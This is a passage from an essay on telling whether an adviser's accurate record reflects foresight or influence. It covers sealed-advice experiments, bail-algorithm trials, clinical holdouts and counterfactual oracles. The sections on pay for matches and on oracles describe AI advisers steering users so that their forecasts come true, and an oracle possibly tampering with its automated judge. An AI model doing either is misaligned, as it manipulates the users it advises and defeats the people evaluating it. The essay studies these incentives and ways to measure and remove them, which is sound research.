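# How to tell whether accurate advice reflects foresight or influence over users

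## Two ways for advice to come true

Advice about the future can prove right for two reasons. The adviser may have known something about what was coming, or someone may have acted on the advice and so brought the outcome about. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank that rates a loan applicant as likely to default and therefore charges her a higher interest rate. The higher rate strains her finances, she defaults, and the bank records a correct forecast.

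Social scientists have argued about such cases for a century. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. Machine learning researchers came to the subject late, because their standard theory assumes that the data stay the same whatever a model predicts. Since 2020 they have used the term "performative prediction" for a prediction that changes the probability of the outcome it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives two everyday examples. A video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A traffic service reports that a road is clear, so drivers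 switch to it and the road fills up.

The same question arises for AI assistants that advise people about work, health or money. If a developer rewards an assistant whenever outcomes match its advice, the assistant may get better at predicting outcomes or at influencing users, and its record of accuracy will improve either way.

### Terms and an identity

Here, an adviser is a person, model or assistant that gives a user a forecast or recommendation. A match occurs when the outcome turns out as the advice said it would, and the match rate is the share of advice that ends in a match. Sealed advice is advice that is recorded but hidden from the user and anyone else who could act on it.

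The definitions that matter most use potential outcomes, the statistician's device for talking about causes. A potential outcome is what would happen to a given user under a given condition, whether or not that condition occurs. Take one user and one piece of advice, with wording that the adviser fixes before anyone decides whether to show it. Let M(1) equal 1 if the outcome would match the advice when the user sees it, and 0 otherwise. Let M(0) equal 1 if the outcome would match the same advice when it stays sealed, and 0 otherwise. Only one of the two ever happens to any one user. Averaged over a population of users, they give:

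- Foresight rate = average of M(0), the match rate of sealed advice.
- Influence effect = average of M(1) minus average of M(0).
- Match rate when shown = foresight rate + influence effect.

The last line is an identity that follows from the definitions, so it assumes nothing about how users think or how the adviser works. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a model's error in much the same way, into its error on the existing data and the change in that error after deploying the model shifts the data. They call the resulting "two ways to be good at prediction" learning and steering. Here, steering has a narrower meaning, covering only influence that the adviser exerts because influence raises its reward. An adviser whose remarks influence people for any other reason has an influence effect but does not steer.

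### Two assistants with the same record

In this invented example, two career assistants, A and B, tell users whether they will still be in their current job in six months. Both draw users from the same pool, and both are right 80% of the time. Suppose we also know how often each would have been right if nobody had seen its advice, and that 55% of users who get no advice stay in their jobs.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
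|---|---|---|
| Match rate when shown | 80% | 80% |
| Foresight rate (match rate when sealed) | 78% | 62% |
| Influence effect | 2 points | 18 points |
| Match rate of always guessing "stay", sealed | 55% | 55% |
| Skill over guessing | 23 points | 7 points |

The influence effect is an assistant's public accuracy minus its foresight rate, which gives 80 − 78 = 2 points for A and 80 − 62 = 18 for B. Skill over guessing is the foresight rate minus the constant guess's score, which gives 78 − 55 = 23 points for A and 62 − 55 = 7 for B. Each assistant beats the constant guess by 25 points on its public record. Nearly all of A's lead is knowledge about jobs and employers, while more than two thirds of B's lead comes from what users, or people around them, did after hearing the forecast. For example, an employee who hears from B that she will be gone by spring might stop volunteering for projects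 and start answering recruiters.

The influence effect is a net figure. Showing the advice turns some misses into matches, but it can also turn matches into misses, as when a user who would have left hears that she will leave and resolves to stay. For B, 38% of sealed forecasts miss and 20% of shown forecasts miss. Showing the advice therefore creates a match for at least 18% of users, if it spoils none, and for at most 38%, if it spoils one for 20%. A's effect is only 2 points, but showing its advice could still create a match for up to 22% of users and spoil one for up to 20%.

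The effect of showing a forecast can also be negative. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospital models that forecast which patients will soon be readmitted. A forecast of high risk triggers follow-up care, which prevents the readmission and makes the forecast wrong. Such a model would have a lower match rate when shown than when sealed, but its users would have good reason to keep it.

### Why calibration does not settle the matter

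Calibration, the usual test stricter than accuracy, can also fail to distinguish A from B. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it uses. If A and B attach 80% confidence to everything they tell users, and "you will stay" and "you will leave" each come true 80% of the time, both assistants are perfectly calibrated.

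The test fails because calibration compares forecasts with M(1), what happened after people saw them. The foresight rate depends on M(0), and a log of shown advice contains no values of M(0). An assistant with an 80% record could therefore have any foresight rate from 0 to 100% without contradicting the log. Neither a longer log nor a breakdown by age or industry narrows this range. Knowing that 55% of unadvised users stay helps only a little. If the assistant forecasts "stay" for 55% of its users, its foresight rate could still be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

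A much older result shows that a forecaster can often make a public forecast that comes true. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which may. They asked when a public prediction could change events and still come true. Herbert Simon asked the same question about election forecasts that year. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a simple version of their answer. It starts from a response function R, where R(p) is the outcome if the forecaster announces p, and both p and R(p) lie between 0 and 1. The forecast comes true if R(p) = p. If R has no jumps, its curve runs unbroken from the left edge of the unit square to the right, so it must touch or cross the diagonal, where the outcome equals the announcement.

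An invented example shows how this affects a track record. A consultant forecasts the share of a firm's staff who will still be there in six months. If she keeps quiet, 55% stay. If she announces a share p, the share who stay is 0.30 + 0.5p, because confidence in the firm spreads among staff. If she announces the 55% she privately expects, 57.5% stay and her forecast is wrong. If she announces 60%, exactly 60% stay. Her public record is then perfect, even though the same forecast would have been five points too high if she had kept it to herself.

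The 1954 result has limits. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole exchange economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gets a positive result in a different setting, where forecasts concern individuals and can affect their outcomes but not the recorded facts about them. Outcomes there can respond to forecasts in any way, however abruptly, provided that they stay within fixed bounds and the forecaster may randomise. An algorithm that sees only its own forecasts and the outcomes that followed can then become calibrated, both overall and within each of a chosen collection of subgroups, with an error that shrinks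 roughly as one over the square root of the number of cases. Perdomo remarks that someone looking at the resulting data might well believe that the predictor has no influence and is simply very good.

His paper also contains an example in which calibration is worthless. Everyone is alike, and the outcome is yes or no. If the forecaster announces a probability p of at most one half, the true probability becomes p + 0.01; if she announces more than one half, it becomes p − 0.01. No single announcement can therefore match the true probability. A forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between one half and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, yet her forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes, and her average squared error is about 0.25, the worst available. A forecaster who always announces 0, or always announces 1, has an error of only 0.01 because she has pushed the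 population to an extreme where forecasting is easy, without learning anything about anyone.

So forecasts can be well calibrated even when they heavily influence users, and even when they carry no information. Distinguishing A from B requires learning about M(0), and the most direct way to do that is to withhold some advice at random.

### What the advice claims

Sealing is the right comparison for plain forecasts, such as "You will still be in this job in six months," but not for other kinds of advice. If we read this forecast as a claim about what will happen anyway, it is true if the user would still be in the job in six months without ever hearing it. The foresight rate is the share of such forecasts that are true in this sense.

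What would have happened "anyway" depends on what other people customarily do. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) discusses a model that forecast deaths among pneumonia patients and rated those with asthma as low risk. They were low risk because hospitals had always sent them straight to intensive care. The forecast was accurate under that custom, but it would have been badly wrong about an asthmatic patient whom a doctor sent home because of it.

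Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects to the sealed comparison on other grounds. A user who asks a question intends to read the answer, so an answer that assumes she never reads it describes a situation she is not in. This seems right about what an adviser should tell her. If B's users understand its forecasts to mean "this is what will happen now that you have heard me", B is correct 80% of the time and has misled no one. But the objection doesn't undermine the foresight rate as a measurement, because sealed advice is still needed to find out how accurate B would be if nobody read its forecasts.

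Other advice is conditional, such as "If you take the certificate course, you will still be in this job in six months." A low match rate under sealing proves little for this kind of advice, since few people take a course that nobody recommended. Uptake is whether the user does what the advice recommends, and a user who does is a follower. The conditional is true if the user would still be in the job six months after taking the course. To tell whether the course helps, we must compare that outcome with what would happen to the same user if she did not take it. If her job was never in danger, the conditional is true but the course doesn't help her keep the job. Comparing followers with everyone else doesn't settle whether the course helps, because the two groups may have differed before the advice. Mistaking such a difference for an effect is called selection bias.

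An accurate plain forecast can hide what a conditional forecast would reveal. In Swiss administrative data, Zezulka and Genin found that workers at high risk of long-term unemployment had been less likely to get places on the most effective training programmes, although they stood to gain most from them. A caseworker can use an accurate risk score to identify who will probably stay unemployed, but not whom a course would help. If she gives the places to lower-risk workers, the predictions for high-risk workers will keep coming true.

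Advice can also recommend an action, as in "You should leave." If an evaluator counts a match whenever the user leaves, the score measures how often users follow the advice, and a persuasive adviser would do well however bad its recommendations were. To judge the recommendation itself, the evaluator has to compare how the user would fare if she left with how she would fare if she stayed. Possible standards include her pay, her health and her own later judgement, which may disagree. An experiment can measure each of these, but somebody has to choose which to use first. A single remark may also contain both a forecast and a recommendation, as in "It's time to move on, you won't be here by Christmas", and the evaluator has to decide which to score before looking at the outcomes.

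### Outcomes that would have come by another route

Advice can bring about an outcome that would have happened anyway. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, illustrates this with two imaginary coma patients, Avery and Blake. Tests give both a poor prognosis, so doctors withdraw life support, and both die. Blake would have recovered without severe disability, so the prediction changed the outcome, which Mertens calls a transformative self-fulfilling prophecy. Avery would have died anyway, so the prediction changed only how the outcome came about, which Mertens calls an operative one. Merton's original definition required the belief to start out false, so it covered only the transformative kind. Mertens argues that the operative kind is just as genuine, in the same way that a blow in the ring can kill a boxer even if his heart was about to fail.

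The identity sorts the two cases by what would have happened under sealing and ignores how each death came about. For Blake, M(0) = 0 and M(1) = 1, so his death adds to the influence effect. For Avery, both equal 1, so his death counts towards the foresight rate even though the prognosis caused it. This is defensible if the question is how much the adviser knew, since the prognosis for Avery was sound. But it means that an influence effect of 2 points does not show that A's advice had no effect on the other 98% of users. Suppose an employer plans to lay off an employee in May. A tells her that she will be gone within six months, and she resigns in March. The forecast would have matched either way, so her case adds nothing to the influence effect, but she has lost two months' wages and perhaps her severance pay.

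How finely the outcome is described also matters. If A had forecast "you will be laid off", the March resignation would have turned a match into a miss and counted as a negative in the influence effect. How the outcome is recorded can make a similar difference. Mertens imagines a patient whose symptoms vanish after a sugar pill, although his hernia and acid reflux remain. The prediction "this pill will make you better" has come true only in what the patient experiences. Similarly, a career assistant that forecasts "you will feel settled in your job" and is checked against users' own reports could raise its match rate by changing only what users report. It could not do this if it forecast employment and was checked against payroll data.

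Mertens's main worry is about learning. A doctor who withdraws treatment after a false prognosis sees the patient die as forecast, just as after a true one, and so never gets a sign of the error. In *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) add that this holds even if every case so far happens to have been operative, since nobody could check that it was. This is surely correct for the individual patient, as no one can go back and see what would have happened to Blake. But the identity needs only the average of M(0) over a group, which evidence from comparable people with sealed forecasts can supply.

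### Why pay for matches rewards influence

An agent that earns a fixed sum for each match has an expected reward proportional to the foresight rate plus the influence effect, so a point of either adds the same amount to the reward. B would need better information about employers, or better use of what it has, to raise its foresight rate from 62% to A's 78%. It might need only a firmer tone to gain the same 16 points through influence. Where influence is easier, the reward favours it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the danger for an AI oracle, a system that only answers questions. If its designers set it to give the answer most likely to come true and let it choose the wording, it may choose wording that makes the answer come true. The same incentive discourages useful warnings, because a warning that works prevents the outcome it predicts and so doesn't match. Often,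 several answers would each come true if announced. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks about her start-up's chances while investors listen. If the oracle announces a 0.1 or 0.9 chance of success, that becomes the true chance, and 0.8 works too, though precariously. The oracle would be judged fully honest afterwards whichever of the three it gave, but its choice would still be a decision about her company.

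This is an argument about incentives. It gives a reason to expect steering from an agent that can find it, and does not show that any actual assistant has found it. The proposed cure is where the idea of sealed advice comes from. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) sets out a "counterfactual oracle", which now and then has its answer hidden from everyone and sent to an automated judge, and which earns reward only on those occasions. As *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) puts the point, the world in which people read the answer no longer affects the reward, so the incentive to influence that world vanishes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) is more guarded, and warns that a system which cares about reward beyond the present question could still have a motive to manipulate. Sealing advice in order to measure an adviser is a more modest use of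 the same device, and leaves the adviser's reward as it was. (Whether a different scoring rule could remove the motive is a separate matter.)

Influence can be welcome. People consult advisers to be influenced, as Heitzig points out, and an adviser with no influence would be a waste of their time. B's 18 points might come from anxious employees who heard that they would keep their jobs, stopped worrying, and worked well enough to keep them. Zezulka and Genin observe that people usually want forecasts of low risk to be self-fulfilling and forecasts of high risk to be self-defeating. The influence effect does not distinguish a self-fulfilling forecast that someone will keep a job from one that they will lose it, because it counts both as correct. To judge whether B's influence is welcome, one would have to know how the 18 points divide between "stay" and "leave", and which of the two the users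 wanted.

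## Withholding advice at random

Observing M(0) requires sealing some of the advice so that users don't see it. If the sealed advice is chosen at random, the users whose advice is sealed show what would have happened to the others without theirs. The experiment has six steps for assistant B, whose forecasts match 80% of the time when shown and 62% when sealed.

1. B writes a forecast for every user before anyone knows who will see it. If B wrote forecasts only for users who were going to read them, the other group would have nothing to score. If B could tell the groups apart, it might write differently for each.
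2. The experimenter stores each forecast with its date, exact wording and scoring rule. Otherwise someone could later count a remark like "things may change by spring" as a match.
3. A random draw that nobody can foresee or alter decides which users see their forecasts. Without it, staff might show forecasts mainly to users who seemed likely to take them well, which would introduce selection bias.
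4. Sealed users get a neutral reply, and nobody who could act on their forecasts sees them. Silence would be a poor substitute, since a user who asks whether her job is safe and gets no answer may assume the worst.
5. Six months later, the experimenter checks who is still in the job, using the same records and the same effort for both groups.
6. The experimenter compares the match rates of everyone in each group, including shown users who never opened their forecast. Dropping them would undo the draw, because people who avoid news about their jobs may differ from people who read it.

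(A related method, in *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), assigns the predictions themselves at random, which changes what people hear and not just whether they hear it.)

### Two trials with judges

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment of this kind in the courts of Dane County, Wisconsin. The experiment tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime. The scores come with a recommendation either to release the person on a signature or to require cash bail. Court employees calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, and nobody else knew which came next, so prosecutors could not move a case from one group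 to the other.

The first year produced 1,891 cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that showing the judge the algorithm's recommendation raised agreement with it from 69.9% to 75.5%, an increase of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. The second figure alone would overstate the algorithm's influence, because the judge would have made the same decision in most of those cases without the recommendation.

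The judge's totals do not show even this modest influence. The judge released 705 of 943 people on a signature in one group and 705 of 948 in the other, so the recommendations had almost no effect on how often the judge required bail. They did change which people had to pay it, but this is visible only when the decisions are compared case by case with the sealed recommendations.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also examined whether the advice improved the judge's decisions, which agreement rates don't measure. They counted a decision as an error if the judge required bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, or released someone who went on to miss court or offend. Nobody can observe how a person who had to post bail would have behaved without it. But random assignment makes the share of people who would have behaved well about the same in both groups, so this unknown cancels out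 when one error rate is subtracted from the other. The advice had some influence on the judge's decisions but did not detectably change the error rate. Following the algorithm in every case would have tended to produce more errors than the judge made, largely by requiring bail from people who would have caused no trouble.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, in Utah, with 9,855 cases. Judges there decided from written files without a hearing, and the trial randomized defendants rather than cases, so someone arrested twice stayed in the same group. The judge and the recommendation both favoured release in 13.3% of cases when the recommendation was withheld and in 18.0% when it was shown. Including cases in which both opposed release, agreement rose from about 42% to about 48%. The recommendation's influence was therefore about the same as in Wisconsin,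 although agreement rates were nearly 30 points lower.

Some developers withhold all of a model's predictions for a while before launch, which is known as shadow mode. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that in September 2022 listed 100 people as at risk of homelessness within a year. Officials kept allocating rental assistance by their existing method, and 22 of the 100 used homelessness services over the following year. The foresight rate was therefore 22%, but the influence effect can't be measured because there was no comparison group whose predictions were shown. The foresight rate also depends on what officials were already doing, since 12 of the 100 received rental assistance, which may have kept some of them housed.

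### How many users it takes

Let p₁ be the match rate when shown and p₀ the match rate when sealed. The number of users needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the stated size. For B, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.2356) ÷ 0.0324, or about 96 users per group. A matches 80% of the time when shown and 78% when sealed, so the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1716) ÷ 0.0004, or about 6,500 users per group. A's effect is a ninth the size of B's and takes nearly 70 times as many users to detect.

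Detecting an effect takes fewer users than measuring it precisely. With 96 users per group, an estimated effect of 18 points for B would have a margin of error of about 13 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 610 users per group. A trial of A with 96 users per group would probably find no significant effect, but it could not rule out an effect of 10 points.

The groups need not be equal in size. An operator with many users could seal only one forecast in ten. For B, this would mean about 62 users with sealed forecasts and 560 who are shown theirs, and for A, about 3,700 and 33,500. This design requires more users in total than equal groups would, but fewer of them go without advice.

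The sealed group is enough to estimate the foresight rate, but using it alone wastes the data from everyone else. Pooling the two groups without adjustment would bias the estimate. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) offers a way to use both groups when the same problem arises in trials of treatments. In its tests, this method identified the more accurate model more reliably than using the control group alone.

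### What the net effect hides

B's net effect of 18 points is not enough to determine how many matches the forecasts created and how many they spoiled. Users fall into four types, according to whether the forecast would match the outcome under each condition. The experiment gives the total matches under each condition but not the size of each type, so the table shows the two extremes for B.

| Type of user | If showing spoils no matches | If showing spoils as many as possible |
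|---|---|---|
| Match either way | 62% | 42% |
| Match only if shown | 18% | 38% |
| Match only if sealed | 0% | 20% |
| Miss either way | 20% | 0% |

In both columns, 80% of users match the advice when it is shown and 62% when it is sealed. Any case between the two columns fits the data equally well, and recruiting more users would not narrow the range, because no user is in both groups. In Dane County, seeing the recommendation changed the judge's decision to match it in somewhere between 5.6% and 30.1% of cases.

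The Utah researchers classify arrested people in the same way, by whether they would be rearrested with and without cash bail. They call those who would not reoffend either way "safe" and those who would reoffend either way "hopeless". Bail would stop the "preventable" group from reoffending and cause the "backlash" group to reoffend.

Results for subgroups can narrow the range. Suppose half of B's users are recent hires, whose match rate rises from 50% when the forecast is sealed to 94% when it is shown. The other half are long-serving staff, whose rate falls from 74% to 66% because some hear that they will leave and resolve to stay. The overall rates are still 62% sealed and 80% shown, but showing the forecast must have created matches for at least 44% of the recent hires (22% of all users) and spoiled them for at least 8% of the long-serving staff (4% of all users). An experimenter could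 instead assume that showing a forecast never spoils a match, which would make the created share exactly 18%, but that assumption seems hard to believe for forecasts about people's own jobs.

### Hearing the advice and acting on it

B's influence may run through the user or through other people who learn of the forecast. *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, an essay about systems that infer people's mental states, suggests separating the stages. A prediction can be generated without being shown, shown without anyone acting on it, or used to decide on an action. Suppose B's forecasts can also go to the user's manager, who gives the best projects to staff she expects to keep. The experimenter can then randomise separately whether the user hears the forecast and whether the manager does. These match rates are invented:

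| | Manager not told | Manager told, and acts |
|---|---|---|
| User not told | 62% | 67% |
| User told | 73% | 80% |

Telling the user adds 11 points if the manager knows nothing. The manager's action adds another 7 if the user has been told but only 5 if not, so it has slightly more effect on users who know what to expect. Splitting the effect like this requires large groups, with about 280 users in each to detect the 11 points, about 1,430 for the 5 points, and about 16,000 for the 2-point difference between 7 and 5.

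The middle stage, showing advice without anyone acting on it, is possible only if someone other than the user takes the action. An experimenter cannot give a user a forecast about her own job and prevent her from acting on it. Comparing users who acted with users who didn't would bring back selection bias, because users would choose their own group. The trials with judges tested action without disclosure. Arrested people did not know whether the judge had seen a score, so the score could affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision, unless the judge told them how risky they looked on paper.

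Random assignment doesn't correct for advice that changes only what users report. A user who reads a forecast that she will feel settled in her job may feel the same as before but start to call that feeling "settled". Psychologists call this kind of change response shift. It happens only in the shown group, because only that group has read the forecast, so it counts towards the influence effect.

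The essay recommends blinded assessment, delayed measurement and alternative measures of the same thing. It also points out that a clinician who has seen the model's classification can no longer judge independently. For B, an interviewer who knows neither the forecast nor the user's group could ask about work in words that B never uses. The user can't forget what she read, so records that don't depend on her account, such as sick days or job applications, are useful checks. If the influence effect were 18 points in self-reports but close to zero in such records, B would probably have changed mainly what people said.

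### Holdout groups in medicine

Withholding scores at random can also help keep clinical risk models accurate when they are retrained. If doctors treat the patients with high scores and the treatment works, fewer of those patients fall ill, and a model retrained on their records will underestimate the risk to similar patients. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) propose withholding scores from a random set of patients, who receive ordinary care, and retraining only on their records. They warn that patients who received a score but no treatment cannot replace this group. Doctors usually have reasons for not treating someone, and the score may be one of them.

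They choose the size of the holdout by minimising the total cost of illness:

Total cost = k₁n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

Here N is the number of patients and n is the number held out. The cost per patient is k₁ without a score and k₂(n) with a score trained on n held-out patients. The cost k₂(n) falls as n grows. The holdout needs to be large enough to produce a good score for everyone else without leaving too many people without a score.

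Their worked example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. In a population of 5 million, they expect about 400,000 pregnancies in the five years between updates. One of their two methods gives a best holdout size of 10,271 (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), or about 2.6% of the pregnancies. The other gives 13,313, but the expected number of cases differs by only eight (8,172 against 8,164), so the exact size hardly matters. When in doubt, they advise choosing a larger holdout, because harm can rise faster when the holdout is too small than when it is too large. They did not have the score's original data, so they used synthetic data to estimate how its accuracy would improve with more patients.

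This holdout was designed for retraining, but it could also measure influence. If an adviser like A sealed 10,271 of 400,000 forecasts, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an influence effect as small as about 1.2 points.

Researchers can also randomise when people start to receive advice. *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* reports a "stepped wedge" trial, in which 32 general practices in Wales received a tool for predicting emergency hospital admissions at different, randomly chosen times. Among 230,099 people, the tool raised emergency admissions by 1% and health service costs by £76 per person. The trial measured admissions rather than the accuracy of individual predictions, so it doesn't give an influence effect in the sense used here. It does show that a prediction tool can increase an event that doctors might be expected to use it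 to prevent.

### Sealing as a training signal

Sealed advice can also determine an adviser's reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, give the formula for the counterfactual oracle, the question-answering system that earns reward only when nobody reads its answer:

R = I × S(F, o)

F is the quantity in question, such as a company's profit, and o is the oracle's answer. I equals 1 if a random "erasure" hides the answer and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², which means that reporting the true average of F gets the best expected score. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the outcome and then rewards the oracle. If there is no erasure, the oracle is shut down without a reward before anyone reads the answer. The oracle's best strategy is therefore to report what it expects F to be if nobody reads the answer.

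Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company earned its baseline profit if the prediction was erased, or 70% of its baseline plus 60% of the prediction if the prediction was published. For example, a company with a baseline of 6 and a published prediction of 6 would earn 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network's error on erased predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody heard the prediction.

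Under the same formula, an oracle rewarded for its published predictions could learn to predict 10.5 for that company, because publishing that figure makes the profit 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. The oracle would then have a perfect public record with a figure 75% above the baseline. Learning only from erased predictions removes this solution but leaves visible errors in the published ones.

Using several oracles can bring the problem back. If one oracle's answer is erased and its users ask a second oracle the same question, the first is no longer predicting a world without advice. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that users must not do this. But rival firms may run similar oracles without consulting one another. Suppose two such oracles predict the same company's profit, and each independently erases 1% of its answers. When one answer is erased, the other is almost always public, and investors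 respond to it as they would have to the erased one. Each oracle then learns from outcomes that the other has influenced. If both keep retraining, their predictions for the company with a baseline of 6 settle at about 10.4, almost as high as if they had learned from their own published answers. The firms could prevent this by sharing a random draw, so that they erase all answers to a question together, but they would have to know about one another and cooperate.

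Another objection is that an oracle clever enough to manipulate people might tamper with the automatic judge, which scores its answers when they are withheld and nobody reads them. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the judge can't be manipulated, so whoever builds it must solve much of the safety problem. They also assume that the oracle optimizes only for the current question. Still, the design removes the reward for manipulating readers, the incentive most relevant to an ordinary adviser, and a judge that compares a number with a payroll record can be manipulated in fewer ways than a person can.

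Rare erasures also make learning slow, and an oracle that received zero reward after every published answer might draw the wrong lesson from those zeros. One reply is to skip the published cases in training altogether. Another is to train the system in advance and use erasures only to keep it up to date. Because the erasure comes after the answer, the erased cases are a fair sample of the questions that users actually ask, which a fixed training set may not be. (The results of training language assistants on sealed episodes come later.)

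The method also limits which questions an oracle can usefully answer. For example, asking "will this treatment work?" is useful only if someone gives the treatment after an erasure and records the result.

Two variants reduce the need to hide real answers. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) applies the idea to a system that only predicts the next observation in a series. A special symbol marks past erasures, and the system makes each prediction as if the symbol had just appeared. Comparing its predictions with and without the symbol gives an estimate of how much publishing the prediction would change the outcome. This is the adviser's own estimate of its influence, so someone would have to check it against real sealed cases. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* limits erasures to the world model the system plans with, so users lose no answers.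 But if people have read every past answer, the system has no direct evidence of what happens when an answer goes unread.

### How the comparison fails

Sealing controls only one source of advice, and a user who gets a neutral reply from B may ask another assistant the same question. If a third of the sealed group do so and get equally influential forecasts that agree with B's, the sealed match rate rises from 62% to 68%. The measured effect then falls from 18 points to 12, and detecting it takes about 206 users per group instead of 96. The comparison still measures the practical difference B makes when other advisers are available, but it understates B's influence on people who rely on B alone and overstates B's foresight. Experimenters can ask both groups afterwards where else they looked for advice.

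Professionals who see some of the advice can cause a similar problem. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out that clinicians may learn how a score works and apply what they learn to patients without one. Judges in the bail trials could have done the same, which would make the measured effect too small. Assigning some clinicians only patients whose scores are sealed would prevent this, provided those clinicians are chosen at random.

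Users also talk to one another. If a shown user tells a colleague that B forecast layoffs, the colleague may start looking for work even though her own forecast is sealed. Randomising whole firms keeps colleagues in the same group, but colleagues tend to have similar outcomes, so each user adds less information. With 20 users per firm and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' outcomes, the experiment for B would need about 187 users per group rather than 96.

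Some online platforms keep long-running holdout groups that never receive new features, which can dilute the effects measured in later experiments. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) considers features that work on a link between two users. A link to someone in the holdout never gets the feature, even if the other user is in the treated group. If the holdout contains a share f of users and the experiment contains a share p, half of whom are treated, then treated users get only (1 − f)(1 − p/2) of the full exposure. With a 10% holdout and a 20% experiment, this is 81%, so the analyst has to divide the measured effect by 0.81.

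The two groups may also drop out at different rates. Suppose that half of the shown users whose forecasts missed never answer the follow-up, perhaps because they have lost interest in B. For every 100 shown users, the experimenter sees 80 matches and 10 misses, a match rate of 89%. If everyone in the sealed group answers, the effect appears to be 27 points instead of 18. Counting the missing users as all misses or all matches gives lower and upper bounds on the effect, here 18 and 28 points. This range can be too wide to establish a small effect. If 2% of each group were missing and the rest matched at A's usual rates, A's effect could be between roughly zero and 4 points.

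Long conversations are harder to deal with because B can influence the user before it gives a forecast. Suppose B spends ten turns dwelling on a user's complaints about her manager and then forecasts that she will leave. If the experimenter seals only the forecast, those ten turns may still lead her to leave. If conversations like this had raised the sealed match rate from 62% to 74%, the experimenter would measure an influence effect of 6 points and mistake another 12 points of influence for foresight. The experimenter could instead have B write its forecast from a short questionnaire before the conversation starts, and randomise users at that point. That forecast would miss whatever the user reveals later, so the experiment would test a less informed adviser than the one people normally use.

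### The ethics of withholding

Withholding useful advice can hurt people. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial with 15,965 hospital patients, in which doctors in one group received a warning when an AI reading of a patient's heart trace indicated a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in that group had died, compared with 4.3% in the group without warnings. The reduction was mainly among the high-risk patients, and the warnings were valuable because they helped doctors prevent some of the deaths that the AI's readings had indicated were likely.

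Advice that looks useful may also do nothing. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults With Acute Kidney Injury*, tested alerts for 2,208 hospital patients. With the alerts, doctors diagnosed and treated kidney injury more often, but patients did no better. Before these trials, nobody could be sure what effect the advice would have, and this uncertainty is the usual justification for randomising.

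That justification weakens once people know that the advice helps. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, accept this and argue instead from the interests of all patients, since updating a score without a holdout can make it worse for everyone. They think a holdout could be defensible for SPARRA, a Scottish score for the risk of emergency admission within a year, because the danger is rarely immediate and doctors have plenty of other information. They reject one for the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores hospital patients every 15 minutes for a condition that can kill quickly. They say even consent would not be enough there, since the patients are too ill to give it freely. By the same reasoning, an experimenter could withhold a forecast about someone's job, but not a warning that her chest pain needs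 an ambulance.

Consent is awkward even when the stakes are low. A patient who doesn't know she is in the holdout may reasonably expect her doctor to have a score for her. Chislett and colleagues worry that a holdout of volunteers would be unrepresentative. But an experimenter can tell everyone that some forecasts will be held back, ask for volunteers, and randomise among them. The shown and sealed groups are then comparable, although the result may not apply to people who declined.

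## Changing what people are told

An experimenter can let every user hear a forecast and vary what it says, instead of sealing the advice from some users. The adviser first reaches a conclusion about each user and records it privately. A coin toss then decides whether the user hears that conclusion or its opposite. This lets the experimenter separate the effect of the message from the knowledge behind it.

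### Crossing the conclusion with the message

Let r(concluded, told) be the share of users who stay in their jobs, given what the adviser concluded about them and what it told them. Two conclusions and two messages give four such rates, and two kinds of comparison between them:

- Foresight gap = r(stay, told) − r(leave, told), with the same message on both sides.
- Message gap = r(concluded, stay) − r(concluded, leave), with the same conclusion on both sides.

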